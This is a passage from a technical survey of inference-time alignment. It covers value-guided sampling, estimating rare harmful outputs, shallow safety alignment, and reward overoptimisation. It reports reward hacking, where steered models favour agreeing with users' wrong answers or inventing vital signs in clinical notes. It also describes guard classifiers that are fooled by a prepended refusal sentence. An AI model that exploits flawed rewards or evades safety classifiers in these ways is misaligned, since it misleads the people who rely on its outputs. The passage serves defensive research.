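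The experiment used the same story-writing prompt for the base model and the target to isolate the effect of value errors. Its 50 inaccurate value functions came from prompts that asked for the story in other styles, such as a news article. Each favoured the wrong style early in the response and became exact at the end. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, the sampling error was larger when the value estimates were less accurate.

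In a separate test with exact values, the error was larger when the target differed more from the base model at each token, as the theory predicts through action-level coverage. Increasing the number of particles from 2 to 128 reduced the error, and sequential Monte Carlo did better than both best-of-N and token guidance. Particles also helped when χ² was far larger than the number of particles, although the bound gives no guarantee in that case.

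The results on mathematics fit the theory less well. Golowich and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to guide a small Qwen2.5 model on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems. They ran each method 100 times per problem with 32 particles or samples. For the vast majority of problems, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-N, and the pattern was similar on two problem sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

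Golowich and colleagues then took ten of the problems and varied how sharply the process reward model separated good prefixes from bad ones. A larger measured value error often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. Losing correct solutions increases χ², but it doesn't matter to someone who needs only one right answer. Accuracy on such problems is therefore poor evidence that a method samples from its target. The same applies to safety tests that only count harmful outputs, because a sampler that always gives the same refusal would do well on them.

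*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also aims for correct answers more than for an exact distribution. Its method uses rewards for partial text to resample blocks of tokens, then applies Metropolis–Hastings steps to duplicated particles with low rewards. These steps replace the particles' last blocks, using short rollouts to judge the alternatives. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of those in MATH500, more than a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. However, the resampling and the Metropolis–Hastings steps use different target distributions, so the theory for a single target doesn't cover the combination.

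All of these corrections move the sampler toward the finished response's score, even when the intermediate estimates were more accurate. Suppose the final classifier wrongly gives a harmful response a weight of 1, but the value model rated the nearly finished text at 0.1. Token guidance would rarely produce this response. In a particle method that draws tokens from the base model, however, the last step multiplies the weight of any such particle by 1/0.1, or ten, which cancels the value model's low rating. With enough particles, or enough steps of VGB, the harmful response appears as often as the faulty reward implies.

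## Harms that are rare or appear late

Value errors are more dangerous if they tend to make harmful continuations look safe than if they go equally in both directions. They could tend this way when harm is so rare that a sample of continuations misses it, or when it depends on a token late in the response that can't be predicted early on.

### What a sample of rollouts misses

Suppose the base model produces a harmful ending with probability 0.001 after some prefix, and a program estimates this probability from 64 rollouts. The chance that none of the rollouts is harmful is 0.999^64, or about 94%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful ending requires about 3,000 rollouts, and a standard error of 10% of the true probability requires about 100,000.

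| Probability of harm | Chance that 64 rollouts all miss it | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 94% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 99.4% | 29,956 |

The share of harmful rollouts is still an unbiased estimate of the risk. Among 1,000 prefixes of this kind, about 938 estimates would be zero, 60 would be one in 64 (1.6%), and two would be higher. They average to the correct 0.1%, but a program that estimates the risk once per prefix will usually get zero, and otherwise a value at least 15 times too high.

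Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that an average of n samples is almost always zero when the true probability is far below 1/n. The average therefore can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. Zero harmful rollouts out of 64 is weak evidence of safety, because a 95% confidence interval includes harm probabilities up to 4.6%.

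Picking the candidate with the lowest estimated risk then discards the occasional overestimates, which is an instance of the winner's curse. If 20 candidates each lead to harm 1% of the time, at least one will almost certainly show no harm in its 64 rollouts, so the chosen candidate's estimated risk will be zero. Taking the logarithm of an average creates a bias in the other direction, making a prefix look slightly worse than it is, but this bias is negligible when harm is this rare.

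### When guidance needs an early warning

One reply is that exact guidance hardly needs to account for rare harm in advance, because it can block harmful endings later, at the tokens where they separate from acceptable ones. If the target is the base model conditioned on an acceptable response, the prefix in the example has a desirability of 0.999. If none of the sampled rollouts is harmful, the estimate is 1, an error factor of 1.001. If one is harmful, the estimate is 0.984, an error factor of 0.985. Neither error changes the token probabilities much. A safe token is always available at the point of separation, because a prefix with positive desirability has at least one next token with positive desirability.

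The reply depends on accurate estimates at those later tokens. Suppose the harm comes from a single token that the base model picks with probability 0.001, and every ending after that token is harmful. Even one rollout from that point would reveal the harm. But a value model whose estimates lag by one token, like the one in the earlier example with binary digits, can't distinguish the harmful token from its alternatives. The guided system then produces harm at the base model's rate of 0.1%, even though the value model detects every harmful response one token later.

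A late reaction does less damage if the response can still recover. If 5% of the continuations after the risky token are acceptable and the estimates are exact from then on, guidance leads every response to an acceptable ending. However, responses that recover after the risky token are then about 20 times as common as they should be.

Practical systems can also miss a safe continuation that the base model could produce. Einbinder and colleagues' algorithm samples several candidate tokens from the base model and takes the first whose estimated safety exceeds a threshold. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest estimate. If the base model gives the only safe token a probability of 2%, a sample of 20 candidates misses it about two thirds of the time.

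Later tokens can't prevent some harms, because those harms depend on events outside the sampler's control. For example, an AI agent might issue a command that deletes important data once in 1,000 times, depending on the state of the computer. The value formula takes a plain average over such events, so a penalty of 10,000 for the deletion gives the command an expected reward of −10. With β = 1, exact guidance would make the command about 22,000 times less likely than a harmless command that was equally probable before guidance. An estimate from 64 rollouts would leave their relative probability unchanged 94% of the time.

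### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often safety-trained models respond harmfully to harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak. For each of 313 requests, it compared one response, built by always taking the most probable token, with 10,000 random samples. A judge model scored the responses.

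| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At least for small open models, many prompts therefore have a small chance of producing a harmful response. Some of these counts could be due to mistakes by the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge as a source of error. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 50,000, if the rate is similar for all models.

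Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful text more often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of harmful text of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

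They also found that harmless-looking rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimated probability of harm rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model paraphrased the request. This is a problem for learned value models, because they have to average over similar prefixes. A model that gave both versions the same value would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

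Importance sampling can reintroduce the error it is meant to remove. Suppose two kinds of harm each have a probability of 0.0005. The altered model produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, 99% of runs contain no example of the second kind and give an estimate of about 0.0005, half the true total. A run with one example of the second kind gives an estimate about 50 times too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, can't rule out such errors. In most runs of this example, all the harmful samples have the same weight, so the diagnostic looks excellent.

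Yang and colleagues fine-tune the altered model to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty that limits how far it moves from the original. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was a particular token appearing, with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events below 10^-7 were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value, on average across events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a random walk through possible responses. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, that approach found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

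The 800-fold gain was measured on easily defined events rather than realistic harms. Each event was the appearance of a single token, which gave the researchers an obvious signal to train on. It also let them calculate precise reference values by summing the model's probability of producing the token for the first time at each position, so a response contributed information even if the token never appeared. A program could use the same shortcut if it knew which tokens lead to harm. Reading a probability of 0.001 takes one pass through the model, while seeing the token in a sample would take about 1,000 attempts on average.

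The best score for guiding such a search would be the probability that the event eventually happens given the prefix, which is the desirability when the "reward" is the rare event. Yang and colleagues note that learning this probability from rollouts is itself a rare-event problem. If one response in a million is harmful, a million training responses contain about one positive example. They add that Zhao and colleagues' contrastive method also needs examples of the event, which can be just as hard to find.

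### Methods that err in opposite directions

Wu and Hilton studied another source of rare failures, random inputs to models that always choose the most probable next token. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a given token when the true probability was between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and each method could use about 65,000 model calls. Searching for inputs that trigger the token and reweighting them worked better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail. Both worked better than plain sampling.

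In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models and inputs and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many raw estimates were zero, where their error measure is undefined. This correction can't be made when the true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu compared the raw estimates using an error measure that stays finite at zero. The input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest tokens, because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

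Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and perturbs them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. For example, six steps that each keep a tenth of the population give an estimate of one in a million. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. If underestimates count much more heavily than overestimates, the extrapolation method scores better because it is biased upward. The direction of the error therefore depends on the estimator, and someone auditing a dangerous capability might reasonably choose one that tends to overestimate.

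*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses at most 1,000 test queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among up to 90,000 queries. The paper's method extrapolates from the ten riskiest test queries. It underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a bell curve to transformed probabilities from all the test queries. The paper's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful response.

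### Where the probability of harm changes

The exact probability of harm, like desirability, is a martingale along the base model's responses, which limits how well a value model can predict harm in advance. If a response to a prompt is harmful with probability p, the squared changes in the exact probability from token to token sum to p(1 − p) on average, however long the response is.

For example, suppose a prompt leads to harm half of the time, so the expected squared changes in the probability of harm add up to 0.25. If the first token settles whether the model refuses, the probability changes by 0.5 at that token and then stays fixed. If the decisive choice comes at token 200, the exact probability stays at 0.5 for the first 199 tokens. Until token 200, guidance cannot help and even a perfect value model cannot give a warning. If the changes are spread evenly over 500 tokens, each is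 typically about two percentage points. Such changes would be hard to detect with 64 rollouts per candidate, because the estimates have a standard error of six points.

Resampling can locate the decisive tokens. The researcher cuts a finished response at several points, samples new continuations from each cut, and compares how often they end harmfully. A large change between two cuts means that the text between them helped decide the outcome. With 100 continuations per cut, a rise from 10% to 40% would be easy to see, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% would usually be missed because neither cut would probably produce a harmful ending.

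The same procedure applies to reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their answer. If the judge sees only the answer, the value of a partial trace is the probability that the answer will be safe. The model's randomness limits how accurately a probe can predict whether the answer will be safe. If the exact probability of a harmful answer is 30% halfway through the trace, even the best prediction is wrong 30% of the time. Low accuracy early in a trace may therefore mean that the probe is poor or that the model could still produce either a safe or a harmful answer. Resampling from the same point would distinguish the two.

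Importance sampling becomes harder for long traces because the weights have to include every reasoning token. In the earlier example with a relative variance of 1% per token, the relative variance of the product would reach about nine trillion after 3,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues give a formula for reasoning models but tested only models without a reasoning stage, on single-turn requests.

### Alignment in the first few tokens

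Most of the evidence suggests that safety training acts on the start of the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls alignment "shallow" if it changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a refusal. The paper found that the KL divergence between aligned and unaligned models is concentrated in these tokens. Making an unaligned model more likely to begin with a refusal also made it about as safe as an aligned one. A shallowly aligned model looks safe in ordinary tests, but its safety quickly breaks down if the response begins differently.

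Exact steering would also produce some of the concentration at the start. If the first few words settle whether a response refuses, the desirability changes there and stays nearly constant afterwards, so the target differs little from the base model later on. The problem is with responses that have already begun to comply. Many of their continuations are harmful but some are not, so exact steering would still change the later tokens, while a shallowly aligned model mostly continues as the base model would.

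The usual training objective does little to correct this, because errors at prefixes that the trained model rarely reaches have little effect on it. Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request in one of every 10,000 responses, and 90% of the base model's continuations from there are harmful. With a penalty of 5 for a harmful continuation and β = 1, following the base model after that opening lowers the regularised objective by only about 0.0002. If something forces the response to begin this way, the loss at that prefix is 2.26, which is 10,000 times as large.

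Two later papers explain the effect through gradients, which determine how training changes a model's weights. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, a training example that begins with "Sorry" produces a strong gradient at that word. After "Sorry", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well, so the gradients at later words are weak. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this pattern persists over a fixed number of training steps for both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. The model's predictions at late positions therefore stay close to the base model's.

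*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get stronger training signals because they influence all later predictions, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. This is less convincing as a complete explanation because a language model uses the same weights at every position. All these accounts predict the same concentration of the KL divergence, so measuring that concentration doesn't show which is right.

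Training can reduce the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that bypass the opening tokens. Shallow alignment is therefore a common result of current training rather than an unavoidable property of language models.

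*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead moves the decision to a token that the model writes after assessing the request. This token controls the rest of the response. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token, and fades afterwards. This could make value estimation easier, because most rollouts could be concentrated near that token, but an error there would be especially harmful.

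Shallow alignment creates a risk for methods that derive values from the log-ratios between a fine-tuned model and its reference model. If the two models assign nearly equal probabilities to late tokens, the implied soft value hardly changes there. Guiding another model with these ratios would then steer the first few tokens but do little to correct a response that starts badly. This follows from the formula, but the size of the effect in guided systems would need to be measured.

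Decisive tokens can also occur later. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* compared rules for choosing which tokens to guide. Guiding only the opening tokens helped somewhat, but the most reliable rule was to guide tokens where the base model's next-token distribution had high entropy, meaning that several continuations were plausible. Guiding between 20% and 80% of the tokens gave the best balance between reward and computation. High entropy is only an approximate sign of a safety decision, since a model can split its probability between two equally harmless words or put almost all of it on a harmful one.

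### Why learned values may react late

In the same experiments, value models trained with the standard loss, which labels every prefix with the final reward, gave nearly the same estimate for every token, especially after the early positions. Some of this flatness is correct, because the exact value stops changing once the outcome is settled. But a network may also recognise a training response from its opening and output the known reward for everything that follows, without learning which later words matter.

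A looser loss requires only that the average estimate over a response match its reward. The resulting estimates varied more and fell at passages that lowered the quality of the text. On 100 harmful prompts, guidance with the standard loss raised a Qwen model's average reward from −6.47 to 12.99, and the looser loss raised it to 16.25. For a Llama model, the standard loss raised the average from −21.17 to −6.37, and the looser loss raised it to −3.78. However, the looser loss doesn't force any single estimate toward the true value, because a model could rate one prefix too high and another too low by the same amount without increasing the loss.

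Einbinder and colleagues add a loss term that penalises sudden changes between neighbouring estimates, to make predictions more stable and better calibrated. But exact values do change suddenly when one token settles the outcome. Suppose a token lowers the probability of a safe ending from 99% to 1%. The log-odds fall by 9.2, which adds 84 to the unweighted penalty if the estimate falls at once, but only 8.4 if it falls evenly over ten tokens. Any part of the fall that comes after the decisive token is too late to help avoid that token. The actual effect depends on the term's weight and on how strongly the rest of the loss favours a quick reaction.

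A probe may also read activations at the wrong token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a language model's activations gave a much weaker signal of harmfulness at ordinary generated tokens than at special tokens inserted into the response, which normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The signal at the inserted tokens grew clearer as the harmful text got longer. A model can therefore hold information about harm that a probe on the latest generated token would largely miss. But recognising harm in existing text is different from predicting harm that hasn't appeared yet, and a clearer signal later in the response doesn't help choose an earlier token. Inserting special tokens after each candidate would also require extra computation at every step.

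### Whether the errors hide harm systematically

No published work seems to compare value error on harmful and harmless continuations of a base model, so the claim that value models systematically underestimate harm is an inference. The mathematics supports it for small samples of rollouts, where most estimates of rare harm are zero. For trained value models, the evidence is indirect, and some training choices favor overestimation instead.

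Because unsafe responses are rare in their training data, Einbinder and colleagues use a focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that the model predicts badly. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, this loss is not lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. With a common setting (an exponent of 2 and no separate class weights), it is lowest when the model predicts about 7% for a prefix with a 0.1% chance of harm, and about 15% for one with a 1% chance. The model would overstate both risks and shrink the tenfold difference between them to about twofold.

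A fair test for systematic error would sample many new continuations from each prefix, estimate the true probability of harm, and compare the value model's errors at prefixes with different true risks. For rare harm, researchers would need thousands of rollouts per prefix or a reliable form of importance sampling. They would also need to choose the prefixes without looking at how the original responses ended, because selecting responses that ended harmfully would make even correct early estimates look too low. For example, if the exact probability of harm at the prompt is 0.001, a perfect value model's estimate at the prompt is 0.001 even for the one response in 1,000 that turns out badly.

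A check that takes less computation uses the martingale property. Averaged over a large set of the base model's responses, the exact probability of harm must be the same at every position and equal the final share of harmful responses. The average must still count responses that have ended, at their final value, because harmful and harmless responses may differ in length. If a value model's average is 0.1% at token 10 and the final share is 1%, its early estimates are too low overall. A model that passes can still be wrong at individual prefixes, because overestimates at harmless prefixes can cancel underestimates at dangerous ones.

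## When the reward itself is wrong

The methods described so far assume that the reward scores finished responses correctly. Fresh rollouts scored by the same reward can reveal a poor value estimate, but they can't reveal an error in the reward, because their scores contain the same error. Finding it takes a judgement that doesn't depend on the reward, such as that of a person reading the responses.

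Write the learned reward as r̂(y) = r(y) + x(y), where r is the true reward and x is the error. Exact steering toward r̂ then samples from

π̂*(y) = π*(y) · exp(x(y)/β) / E_π*[exp(x/β)]

If the reward for each response is off by x, the resulting target is the correct one reweighted by exp(x/β). An error shared by every response to a prompt cancels, but stronger steering (a smaller β) magnifies any differences in error between responses. If a response is overrated by two points, its weight is multiplied by 7.4 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and about 3,000 at β = 0.25. Overrating can therefore give a single response nearly all of the probability, whereas underrating only makes a response rarer.

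In the earlier example, the base model answers the prompt harmfully one time in ten, and the true reward is −5 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A classifier scores every answer correctly except one in 50 of the harmful ones, or 0.2% of all answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers under exact steering.

| β | Correct reward | Missed harm scores 0 | Missed harm scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
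| 5 | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.075% | 0.29% | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 0.0005% | 0.22% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | almost 0 | 0.22% | 25% |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.22% | 98% |

If the missed answers look acceptable, stronger steering stops helping at 0.22%. If they look slightly better than acceptable, stronger steering first reduces harm and then increases it again. The average true reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of r and r̂ among the steered responses, so stronger steering helps as long as that covariance is positive. In the last column, the covariance changes sign slightly above β = 1, even though the classifier classifies 99.8% of the base model's answers correctly.

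### How much of the gain is real

An error x does much less damage if it is independent of the true reward r among the base model's responses. The factor exp(x/β) then reweights good and bad responses equally on average, so the true reward has the same distribution under π̂* as under the correct target, provided that the average of exp(x/β) is finite. The error only moves the model further from the base model than necessary.

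Suppose r and x are also normally distributed, with variances a and b. Steering then raises the average true reward by a/β and the average error by b/β, so a fraction a/(a + b) of the apparent gain is real. If a = 4 and b = 1, that fraction is 80%. In their 2023 study of reward overoptimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton called a version of this rule the "Regressional Goodhart Identity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

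The regularised objective still penalises the wasted divergence. The KL divergence is (a + b)/(2β²), so the steered model scores (a − b)/(2β) relative to the base model. If the error varies more than the true reward, the steered model scores below the base model, even though its average true reward is higher. The best correction is to multiply r̂ by a/(a + b), or equivalently to raise the temperature, and steering then always improves the score.

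These results fail if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The average of exp(x/β) is then infinite at every β, so π̂* does not exist. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some models then get an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. These models produce extreme scores slightly more often than the base model does. Suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A model that scores above 1,000 once in 100 responses, and otherwise writes like the base model, gains about 15 points on average with a KL divergence of 0.15. One that scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation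 of 1, a 15-point gain would require a divergence of at least 112.

If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so almost none of the gain is real. This result doesn't require the error and the true reward to be independent. It shows that such models exist, but not that a steering method will find them. A bounded reward rules them out. Reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent with light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

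It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true quality. In one counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The score equals the true reward when that reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has an error with standard deviation 2 when it is inside. More than 99% of the responses that score above 4 are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. The paper says their average true reward approaches zero as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the noisy range, but in either case stricter selection stops helping.

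Open reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13. They attribute the overoptimisation that still occurs in practice to dependence between error and true quality.

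### Why better sampling can make things worse

A poor sampler often misses the rare responses that a wrong reward overrates. For example, a program might use soft best-of-N to approximate the target in the last column of the earlier table at β = 0.1.

| Responses drawn | Share of harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| Exact target | 98% |

Ten draws are enough to avoid the harmful outputs that the classifier detects, and they rarely include one that it scores too highly, but a thousand draws usually do. Spending more computation on particle methods or backtracking can have the same effect, as can a more accurate value function, because the target itself is wrong.

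*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for ordinary best-of-N. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on selected responses is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for 100 draws. For 10,000 draws it is 1, which is uninformative because the error can't be larger than that anyway. The paper constructs cases in which the loss of true reward grows at about this rate. Exact steering can favour wrongly scored responses even more, because it can make a response up to exp(1/β) times as likely, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

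Their remedy, which they call pessimism, replaces the exponential weight with a linear one:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution is the best trade-off between learned reward and chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average at least 0.1 under the base model, no response becomes more than ten times as likely at β = 0.1. The algorithm estimates λ from N responses and then uses rejection sampling. With a well-chosen β, its worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee, and drawing more responses doesn't weaken this guarantee.

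Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and up to 8,192 responses per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model on GSM8K and on MMLU's mathematics and chemistry questions.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
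| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than not selecting at all, and the pessimistic method removed most of that drop. Elsewhere the differences were often within the margin of error, which was about one point on GSM8K and five or six on MMLU. The pessimistic method used the best β found for each task, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

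### Choosing when to stop

Soft best-of-N is a partial remedy because it doesn't always pick the response with the top score. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) bound how much true reward it loses, using an error measure that depends on steering strength. This measure is the mean squared error when steering is weak and approaches the largest squared error as steering gets stronger. If the reward is wrong by a full point on one response in 10,000 and exact otherwise, the measure rises from about 0.0002 at β = 1 to 0.12 at β = 0.1 and 0.91 at β = 0.01. The bound also gets worse if the base model rarely writes the responses that score highest under either the true reward or the flawed one, so a better base model reduces the damage from a given reward error.

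Aminian and colleagues tested this on prompts that probe for harmful answers. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote up to 256 responses per prompt, and another language model judged harmlessness. With a weak reward model, the responses selected by best-of-N became less harmless as the number of responses grew, and softer selection reduced the decline. Both effects were small, since the scores stayed close to 0.5. With a strong reward model, scores rose to around 0.8.

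In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) look for the point at which to stop optimizing a learned reward. They define reward hacking as the range beyond a threshold where the learned reward and the KL divergence keep rising while the true reward falls. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both learned and true scores to find the number of draws, or the temperature, at which the true reward stops improving. For soft best-of-N, this is where the covariance between the true reward and the learned reward's ranking reaches zero.

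The search relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses are bad in the bottom half of the learned reward's ranking, good from there to the top 1%, bad from there to the top 0.01%, and good above that. Best-of-N then returns a good response 49% of the time with one draw, 90% with ten, 10% with 1,000 and almost always with 100,000. The theorem still holds for best-of-N if quality rises and then falls along the ranking, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.

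In a synthetic test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between learned and true reward in the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-N at the tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on up to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In the runs where hacking appeared, tuning found the peak in true reward. When the learned reward conflicted with the larger model's reward throughout, the best setting was no steering. HedgeTune needs true scores to find any of these settings, and the calibration sample could miss rare harms.

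Limiting the reward is another way to contain errors. If every score lies between 0 and B, no error can change the relative weight of two responses by more than a factor of exp(B/β). Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply such a limit to token guidance in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Under this limit, the best reward for a user gives B to responses above a quality threshold and 0 to those below. The threshold is the average quality of the steered model's responses. They use a smoothed version of this reward and estimate the threshold for each prompt from ten base-model responses.

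With Qwen3-8B on one dialogue dataset, this raised controlled decoding's average reward from 3.09 to 3.23, compared with 2.76 for the base model. GPT-4 rated the shaped method's responses as better than or equal to those of unshaped guidance about 67% of the time on average. Counting ties as successes inflates that figure, since identical methods would score above 50%. The model that guided the text also computed the average rewards, so they don't measure whether shaping protects against that model's errors. On another dataset, an unbounded alternative that rescaled rewards by their standard deviation reduced controlled decoding's reward from 2.95 to 2.65, below the base model's.

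### Labelling the outputs that steering will favour

These remedies limit how far steering can exploit a wrong reward. Developers can also repair the reward with a small number of expert labels, but labelling ordinary base-model outputs rarely turns up the ones the reward overrates. In the safety example, there is an 82% chance that 100 labelled answers include no harmful answers that the reward overrates.

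Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose *envelope sampling* to choose which outputs to label. They prove that a model steered toward the repaired reward falls short of the best regularised objective by at most

(1/2β) · (coverage factor) · (variance of the remaining reward error)

The variance is over the distribution from which the developers draw outputs for labelling. The coverage factor is the largest possible ratio of an output's probability after steering to its probability in that distribution. If the developers label base-model outputs, the variance can be tiny and the coverage factor enormous.

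The envelope distribution minimises the worst-case coverage factor. It assigns each output the highest probability that the output could have under the target for any reward close to the current judge, then rescales these maxima to sum to one. An output's envelope probability depends only on its probability under a model already steered toward the judge, with extra weight given to outputs that this model rarely produces. One can sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from the steered model and rejecting some of the common ones. If a judge overrates K equally rare outputs with a total base probability of ε, finding them all takes on the order of K log K labels when sampling from the envelope, and 1/ε times as many when sampling from the base model.

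In a controlled test, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user stated a wrong answer. The model could give only the right answer or the user's, so the researchers could compute the target exactly. The judge favoured agreement with the user, and steering toward that preference at β = 0.25 raised the share of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on base-model answers, the share stayed above 33%, but 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

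A more realistic test used clinical notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, and the researchers then fine-tuned the note-writing model against the revised judge.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality score |
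|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A stronger language model supplied the labels and quality scores, because physician review was impractical at this scale. Dandapanthula and colleagues also assume that the true reward is close to the judge, an assumption developers typically can't verify. Neither experiment used token guidance. Its target has the same form, so a repaired reward should help there too, but any value model trained on the old reward would need retraining.

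### Which way safety rewards err

Safety classifiers make some errors in a consistent direction. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines the training data of *guard models*, language models that classify prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. In one dataset, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In another, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as evidence of safety, even if harmful content follows.

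To test this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to the beginning of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. The table shows how often at least one of three refusal sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless, compared with three sentences that don't refuse.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
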